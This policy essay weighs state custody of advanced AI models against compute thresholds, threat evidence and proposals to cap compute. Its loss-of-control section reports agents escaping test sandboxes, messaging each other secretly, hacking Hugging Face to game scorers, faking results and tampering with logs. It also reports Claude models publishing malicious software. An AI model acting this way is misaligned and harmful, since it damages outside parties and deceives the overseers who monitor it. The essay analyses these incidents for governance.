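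*Beyond Training* (2026), by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, is the most detailed recent treatment of this problem. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement. Ansari would keep training compute for a first screening and add controls on inference. Of the twenty possible controls the paper rates for readiness, fifteen use technology that companies already run commercially.

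That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low or medium skill. Ansari judged none of the controls adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Cloud companies can check the identity of a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, but inference involves a huge number of small, automated requests, and inspecting each one would intrude on users' privacy. If people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company can inspect their requests.

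### Small biological models

A model that designs proteins or DNA doesn't have to learn law, history and programming, so it can be far smaller than a chatbot. Heim and Koessler cite a 2024 estimate that specialised biological tools take about a hundredth as much training compute as general-purpose models.

A lower threshold for biology, like the one in Biden's order, accounts for the difference in size. But Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that compute was the right measure for biological tools. There was little research on whether these tools improve predictably with more compute, and data quality seemed to matter much more. For example, the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants as a precaution. This limited what the model could do with viruses dangerous to people but hardly changed its training compute. A low threshold would also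 cover many university laboratories, so officials would have a long list of models and little idea which were dangerous.

### Figures that nobody checks

A compute threshold also requires an accurate figure for each model's training compute, and outsiders often don't have one. Epoch AI gives no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, two of the leading models of spring 2026. In 2024, Heim and Koessler noted that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the details unimportant while the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable unless a model is close to the threshold.

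Regulators mostly have to rely on what companies report about their training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the European nor the American threshold came with an independent technical way to check the reported figures or whether a developer had declared every relevant training run. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but each company sees only its own customers. Software can distinguish AI training from other work on a cluster with 95 per cent accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to disguise the work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but cannot by itself show whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate.

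The most direct way to count training compute would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have operation counters, but these are meant for debugging and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, so inspectors would wait at least five and a half years. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen more than 400-fold, and even a trustworthy count of FLOP would be a much weaker guide to what a model could do.

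### How long a capability stays scarce

Each of these trends helps other developers catch up with the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and 7 points, so the leaders may have pulled slightly further ahead.

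Other measures give somewhat different estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds, on a separate index, that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. The best closed model at the time still scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

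If a state took custody of the world's best model on its planned release date, anybody could download a roughly equal one about four months later, going by the average lag. Approving a single new government form can take longer than that, up to 208 days (nearly seven months) by Mark and Scher's estimate. Four months might be enough for software companies to repair the flaws such a model could find, but probably not for a country to build up its defences against an engineered disease.

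The lag is an average across general tests, and a particular dangerous skill could take longer to spread. Developers also use their models internally before releasing them, so a state that acted as soon as training ended would gain some time. Custody might lengthen the lag, because competitors could no longer see a model's outputs and use them to distil it. But custody would not stop developers in other countries from training their own models, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

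### Compute as a first filter

Critics of compute thresholds had predicted much of this. In July 2024, before the first reasoning models, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She called the thresholds shortsighted and pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She also warned that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that training compute doesn't capture what a model gains at inference, an objection that has held up especially well.

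Some of Hooker's evidence was weaker. She showed that small models were beating much larger ones, as when Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outperformed Falcon 180B, but she measured size by number of weights, not training compute. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so by the rule of thumb Llama's run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon's took 3.8 × 10²⁴. Falcon had over 22 times as many weights but only about five times the compute. Ranking the two by training compute still puts the weaker model first, but by a much smaller margin than Hooker's comparison suggests.

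Hooker recommended replacing the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would adjust automatically, but it would also depend on how many unremarkable models people released. If hobbyists doubled the number of models published in a year, a rule for the top 1 per cent would cover twice as many models, without any change in the danger.

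Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each of these links is loose. They would therefore use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and would base most safeguards on capability tests. American environmental officials similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they start a full risk assessment.

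Compute suits this first step partly because it is hard to manipulate: a company that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. Capability tests are easier to cheat, because a company can choose flattering ones and a model might deliberately do badly. Compute also still matters among models built with similar methods. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

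Defending a compute threshold as a first filter, which only selects models for closer review, works well against the complaint that it covers harmless models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about registration, where a mistake only means unnecessary paperwork for a company. Under state custody, a company could lose its model through the same mistake. The defence is much weaker against the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models, because nobody reviews the models below it.

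Officials could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but they would then have to examine far more models. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, two years of adjustments would lower Europe's threshold from 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, low enough to cover the small Llama 3 model, which runs on a good laptop. Even an unchanged threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10²⁶.

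Heim and Koessler saw this dilemma and wanted regulators to review thresholds often. They also considered "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute to account for better methods, but advised regulators against using it because researchers did not agree on how to measure it. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. But reasoning models appeared within months of their paper, and the link has weakened faster than they expected.

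### A frontier defined by the best model

Another approach is to ignore compute and compare models with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The paper proposes this definition for deciding which companies should have outside auditors, not for custody. It cites the compute of the main training run as a proxy that went wrong because reinforcement learning and inference have become more important.

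The relative definition solves several of the problems. It applies the same way whether a developer reached a given score through a very large training run, better methods or another model's outputs. It also covers systems, meaning a model with its tools and software, so it can account for some of what happens at inference. An open-weight model four months behind the leaders would be covered however little compute its training took.

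But eight months later the definition would no longer cover the same model, even if its weights were still on the internet. This hardly matters for auditing, since auditors are scarce and should concentrate on the newest systems. It is a problem for custody, as is usual with moving definitions, and the fixed schedule makes it worse because models drop out whether or not anyone has built a defence.

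The number of models covered would also change with the speed of progress. If the best score rises by 15 points in a year, the definition covers everything within 15 points of the top, including open-weight models that are 8 points behind. If progress slows to 5 points a year, those models drop out even though they are still 8 points behind. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered. They also note that their definition misses models that are dangerous in one field and poor at everything else.

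Officials can also apply a relative test only to a model that already exists, so they can't use it to decide which training runs to guard against theft. To apply the test, they would need to know how good the best model is, and a company may not have released or even announced that model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could use one test for general ability and others for particular risks, and apply when any one of them is met. A custody law could use compute to decide which training runs to guard and tests of dangerous abilities to decide which finished models to hold. It would need a separate ability test for each danger, and the biological test would have to apply to small models as well as large ones.

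## The threats offered as grounds for control, and the evidence for each

A custody law with a separate test for each danger needs evidence that each danger is real, and by late 2026 that evidence was much better for some dangers than for others. People who want strong controls on AI mostly cite five threats: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, recursive self-improvement, and too much power in the hands of a company or a hostile state. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do and to play down what went wrong, so it matters whether anyone else has checked it.

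### Biological and chemical weapons

The usual worry is that a chatbot could give an untrained person help that once had to come from an experienced virologist. Leading models score higher than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests don't measure whether a person reading the answers could do the laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants had a well-equipped laboratory but no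 instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, but this difference also fell just short of significance. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

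So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are fairly good evidence against a tenfold effect for novices using 2025 models, but hardly any evidence against a modest one.

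The trial also didn't test more capable attackers. Anthropic's safety policy separates help with making known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, from help with creating new ones, CB-2. In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the models as CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' findings, because a skilled team can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions than a novice.

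But it is a company's judgement about its own product, and an official would find it hard to repeat. MCNAIR reviewed the evidence behind a similar decision on the later Mythos 5.1 and found that it depended heavily on evaluations run by people. These are slow and expensive, so a legal test that relied on them would have trouble keeping up with several new models a year.

All of this evidence concerns what a person can do with a model, so it mainly supports controlling access with filters and customer checks. It also supports guarding the weights of any model that does prove dangerous, since a thief could use it without filters, as the people in the trial did. Moving the model to state servers would not by itself prevent misuse, because the state would need filters too.

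### Cyberattack

The evidence on hacking is stronger, partly because a computer can check at once whether a break-in has worked. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

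AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete. Anthropic had not released a new model between the tests. If a law required each model to be tested only once, on release, the result could therefore become outdated.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a weak reason for reassurance, because it means two companies had the capability rather than one. It is a better argument against a rule aimed only at Anthropic.

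A more serious problem is that nobody was defending AISI's test networks. The model started with network access and was not penalised for setting off alarms. At a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker making five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but on a real network the first failure might alert the staff and ruin the other four attempts. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

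In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

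These results against good software are impressive, but they come from the company that sells the model, and they don't show how the model would perform against an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders. OpenAI did not think the results ruled out a release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September, although the company had said it would at first limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In effect, OpenAI runs a private licensing scheme for one ability of one model. A government could take over the decision about who gets that ability without taking over anything else.

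The case for guarding the weights is that OpenAI's safeguards work only while OpenAI runs the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. Roughly one in twelve got past the model, and other filters had to stop them. A thief with the weights could remove both the refusals and the filters. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, among the new precautions.

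### Loss of control

OpenAI also wanted protection against Astra breaking into systems without being asked, and pointed out that this could happen inside the company, before any release. Other OpenAI models had done this earlier in the summer.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of difficult tasks called ExploitGym. It ran thousands of agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work on a task) in virtual computers that were supposed to be isolated, and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service and then got out to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research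 model for internal use only.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on another company. Many had impossible tasks and seemed to be looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could trick it. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack served no purpose.

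Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained faked results, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to its technical report, OpenAI received an alert on 27 June and traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI shut down the affected service after an outage in early July, repaired it and restarted the tests. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.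 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The delay is probably the episode's best argument for outside inspectors, since one with the power to stop the tests could have done so in June.

Anthropic searched its own records after hearing about the OpenAI incident. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, said that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Anthropic thought at the time that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

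Anthropic later revised its explanation in a fuller assessment, which covers a fourth incident from January and also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

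Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with each other, tried to avoid oversight or pursued goals beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but they were trying to pass a test. In all of these cases a company had told a model to hack something and removed the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, such as planning a holiday. They are also weak evidence for the more extreme fear that a model will deliberately resist being shut down.

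METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, used AI agents to read most of the records, and did not examine the company's safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them to misbehave. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. It does seem major, but nobody can know yet whether it was the last.

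Control aimed at this threat would cover a company's internal testing, including how it isolates its agents and who can stop a run. State custody would not solve the problem by itself, because the state would have to test the models too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

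### Recursive self-improvement

People who argue for control cite AI that improves AI because it could bring on the other dangers faster than legislators or defenders could respond, though it would not hurt anybody directly. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the most outspoken organisations on the subject, described three possible futures: progress might stall, AI might do most of the development while people chose its direction, or AI systems might design their own successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises them.

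In September Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That is a very rapid rise, though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also doesn't mean that research went 26 per cent faster, or any other particular amount. Suppose the figure represents a share of the total working time, and that Claude did its share instantly while everything else took as long as before. The work would then go

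1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

The remaining work limits the pace of development, and The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

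Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a more precise question: could progress in AI keep accelerating by itself, with no additional researchers or chips? In their basic model, better training methods affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the search. The total is

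total effect = direct effect + (effect of methods on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research).

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates if the effects add up to more than 1, because each round of improvements makes the next come proportionally faster, and gradually slows if they add up to less, unless somebody adds people or chips. The direct effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. If it were 0.4 for AI, the help from AI itself would have to contribute more than 0.6 for progress to accelerate.

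Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI to sustain its own improvement by speeding up AI research, each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make that research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. Over eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, research productivity would double at 9 per cent a point and triple at 15. On these numbers AI can't yet sustain its own improvement, but they think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon be high enough.

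They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and a regulator should not treat 15 per cent as a legal limit. A figure of 9 per cent does not mean that progress is slow, because the condition assumes a fixed supply of researchers and chips, and the companies keep adding both. But AI could become very good at improving its scores on AI research tests without getting much better at anything else, and then even a real acceleration might do little to help somebody design a pathogen.

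If this threat justified control, the state would need to control research inside the company, perhaps by limiting the computation that AI agents may spend on developing new models without human approval. Guarding finished models would come too late. The current evidence supports a reporting requirement better than a state takeover. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their training methods improve, how they divide research spending between people and computation, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without those figures, a government couldn't tell whether the threshold was near.

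### Concentrated or hostile power

The concern about power is the least supported by measurement. Anthropic thinks that if AI takes over most development work while people still direct it, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It warns that the same efficiency could be used for authoritarian surveillance and propaganda tailored to each person. The argument is plausible because a dictator needs thousands of officials and police officers, some of whom may refuse an order, and capable AI would reduce the number whose cooperation he needs. But the 100,000 figure is a projection from a company that sells AI, and showing how many people a government or firm could do without would take studies of real organisations.

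The threat from a hostile power often means a foreign state stealing a model. The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 does not prove that a spy could get weights from a well-guarded company, but the Hugging Face episode provides some indirect evidence. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents also attacked their own company's network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. That falls far short of stealing the weights of its best model, but it suggests that a skilled intelligence service might be able to break in. OpenAI has since put further restrictions on access to weights.

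Theft is a good reason to control stored weights, and custody would help if the state guarded them better than the company does. Concentrated power is a reason to control the company, for example through outside auditors or limits on what its chief executive can decide alone. State custody might well make power more concentrated, because a government that took over the best models would add them to the army and police force it already has. Voters and courts can restrain a government in ways that they can't restrain a company's founder, but if AI replaced officials who were reluctant to carry out orders, the government would lose another restraint.

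### How the threat changes the scope

When control is needed depends on the threat. A rule against misuse can take effect when outsiders first get access to a model, while a rule against loss of control has to take effect when the developer first runs it as an agent with tools. A rule against theft applies as long as the weights are worth stealing, even if nobody is running them. The table applies each rule to a few cases.

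| Case | Misuse, from release | Loss of control, from first use as an agent | Theft, for stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, on sale | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's internal research model, during the July tests | Missed: outsiders had no access | Covered | Covered |
| The same model's weights, after OpenAI quarantined them | Missed | Missed unless somebody runs them | Covered |
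| An open-weight model equally good at hacking | Covered, but only useful before the weights are out | Covered in principle, though officials can't find every user | Useless: anybody can download the weights |
| Spam filter | No reason to cover it | No reason to cover it | No reason to cover it |

The most obvious custody law would take charge of dangerous models when companies tried to release them. Such a law would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible, and its agents had been passing messages since May. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a rule on loss of control also has to cover unfinished models. That would bring officials into a company's daily work, a much larger intrusion than approving a product.

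A legislature worried only about misuse could require a licence for release, or just for the dangerous functions, and leave internal research alone. If the worry is theft, the state could set security standards for the buildings and computers that hold the weights, and it would have no reason to regulate which questions customers ask. A bill that cites all five threats but regulates only one object will probably be too broad for some threats and miss others.

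### The evidence needed to cover ordinary software

None of these findings concerns ordinary narrow software. Participants in the biology trial used large general-purpose models, as did the companies and AISI in their hacking tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could write code and use a computer for days at a time, which a credit-scoring model cannot do. Even some quite advanced general-purpose models fall short of that level of danger. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make chemical or biological weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

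Before taking a narrow program into state custody, a government should have to show that the program adds significantly to the harm somebody could do without it, the standard Anderljung and colleagues proposed for dangerous capabilities. The government should also have to show that the harm would be too great for a court to remedy afterwards. A chess engine doesn't meet the first condition. A program that balances a power grid could cause serious damage if it broke down or an intruder took it over, but so could the grid's older software, and the sensible response is to test and secure both.

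A trial of chatbots with novices provides very little evidence about DNA-design models, the narrow systems most likely to qualify. A more useful trial would give trained biologists a harmless design problem, let a random half of them use the model, and compare the results. If 6.6 per cent of people succeeded without help, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, detecting a doubling of that rate with 80 per cent probability would take roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as that trial had. Experts would presumably succeed more often than novices, so a smaller trial might be enough.

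## Proposals to restrict chips, training runs and research for everyone

Testing each model for danger is slow, and for some dangers nobody has designed a test yet. Some campaigners would avoid this problem by setting limits for everyone on chips, on the computation in a training run, or on research that makes training cheaper. An official can enforce a limit on chips or computation by counting, without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. But the limit is hard to set, because a low one covers university laboratories and is difficult to police, while a high one is easy to police but allows most of the models people worry about.

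### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the strictest of these plans in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, and they mainly fear that it would escape human control and kill everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

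The 2025 draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place outside a monitored facility. In effect, the draft would put chips under state custody, since anyone who wanted more than a few could have them only on the governments' terms. People could keep using existing AI applications that were safe.

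An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed, and a training run typically achieves about 40 per cent of that. A year has roughly 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 16 chips perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

A small unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so its owner couldn't train a banned model quickly enough for it to be of much use. But the same chips pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, and nobody would be watching them. Between the two thresholds, compliance with the duty to ask for approval therefore depends heavily on people's honesty.

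The five-year figure also depends on how the chips store numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

Someone determined to cheat would buy more chips. At the original speed, 320 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. They would cost about $10 million and draw roughly 400 kilowatts, little enough to pass for a small factory, so inspectors would probably not find them from electricity records alone. Scher and colleagues would also use sales records, compulsory reporting, spies, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, and they rely on very few companies being able to make the chips.

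The cheat could also put 16 chips in each of 20 buildings and link them over the internet, much as buyers in the 1990s linked slow computers to get round the export limits. Training this way is slower because the chips have to exchange results between buildings, but in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on servers spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is in the range where the draft agreement would require approval.

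### Why the draft also limits research

A cap on computation becomes less effective if training keeps needing less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated that training becomes six times more efficient each year. At that rate, 16 chips starting a year-long run 11 months from now could match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves with today's methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include research into better ways of training on scattered chips. Officials would use interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce the ban.

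It is hard to accept that these restrictions are narrowly targeted, as Scher and colleagues call them. A student who finds a way to train a medical model with half the computation has very likely found a way to do the same for a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues expect that the list of forbidden subjects may grow. American courts would probably protect much of this work, at least in universities, and inspectors have no instrument that detects ideas. The research limits are the weakest part of the plan, but the cap on computation would soon fail without them.

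### The argument for a low limit

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. Governments already require nuclear plants to take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

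Anyone who accepts the 10 per cent figure will find this argument hard to resist, but the figure comes from opinions, which vary a lot. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, even though the question assumed that somebody had already built AI that outperformed people at every task.

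The same authors reject licensing and a joint international project because no regulator or international body knows how to make a superintelligent system safe either. The British institute's trouble with Mythos 5 suggests that this is also a serious objection to state custody. It is weaker if the danger is theft or misuse of a model that its developer can control.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that the agreement could create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. They don't list reduced competition among the drawbacks. A company could presumably keep selling a powerful model it had already trained, even though a newcomer could not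 train a much weaker one.

The authors believe that the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that better AI or new training methods could weaken it. They also expect models trained at the 10²⁴ limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

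### Higher limits with more discretion

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has proposed a licensing scheme for Britain that covers fewer training runs. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make the government's AI Security Institute a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing the risks and shutting down a dangerous system.

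Cloud companies and data centres with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP a second would need a compute licence. That is about 100 H100s, a thousandth of the level at which Biden's order required owners to report their clusters. A cluster just over this limit would take nearly eight years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two limits are badly matched unless the compute licence is mainly meant to stop customers from combining small clusters. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.

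The third licence is for applications built on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application did not make the model significantly more capable. A shop would still need a licence for its customer-service chatbot, so the scheme would affect far more ordinary businesses than its training limit alone would.

ControlAI would also ban AI systems of any size from surpassing human intelligence at general tasks, escaping from their assigned environments or improving other AI systems. Developers could not build a system unless they could make a robust case for its safety. These bans address small but dangerous models, but they require judgements about individual models, which a cap on computation avoids. The ban on AI improving AI is also much too broad as written. It would stop a coding assistant from fixing a bug in a program that trains spam filters.

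Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed far higher caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would allow up to 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running a model. A company would need about 80,000 H100s to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and these would draw some 100 megawatts. A data centre of that size would be very difficult to hide.

Aguirre's cap on the compute used to run a model improves on a rule that counts only training, because running a model with more compute can make it more capable. But at the level he chose, the cap would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. If each of the 1,200 agents had been a copy of a model with 100 billion weights, writing 50 tokens a second, together they would have used about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the cap.

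### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual approach that uses access to advanced chips as an incentive. *Foreign Affairs* discussed this proposal in its article on the nuclear comparison. Belfield wrote the paper while at Cambridge and posted it online in July 2025. It describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades.

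The first institution is domestic regulation. A company planning one of the largest training runs would first have to notify its government, and might later have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A slow response might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, and auditors could detect this without seeing the company's data. If a company refused oversight, the government could stop it from accumulating the chips.

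An International AI Agency would then check that countries' rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could move the largest training runs into a joint public-private project in heavily guarded facilities. That would come close to state custody, although companies would help run the project.

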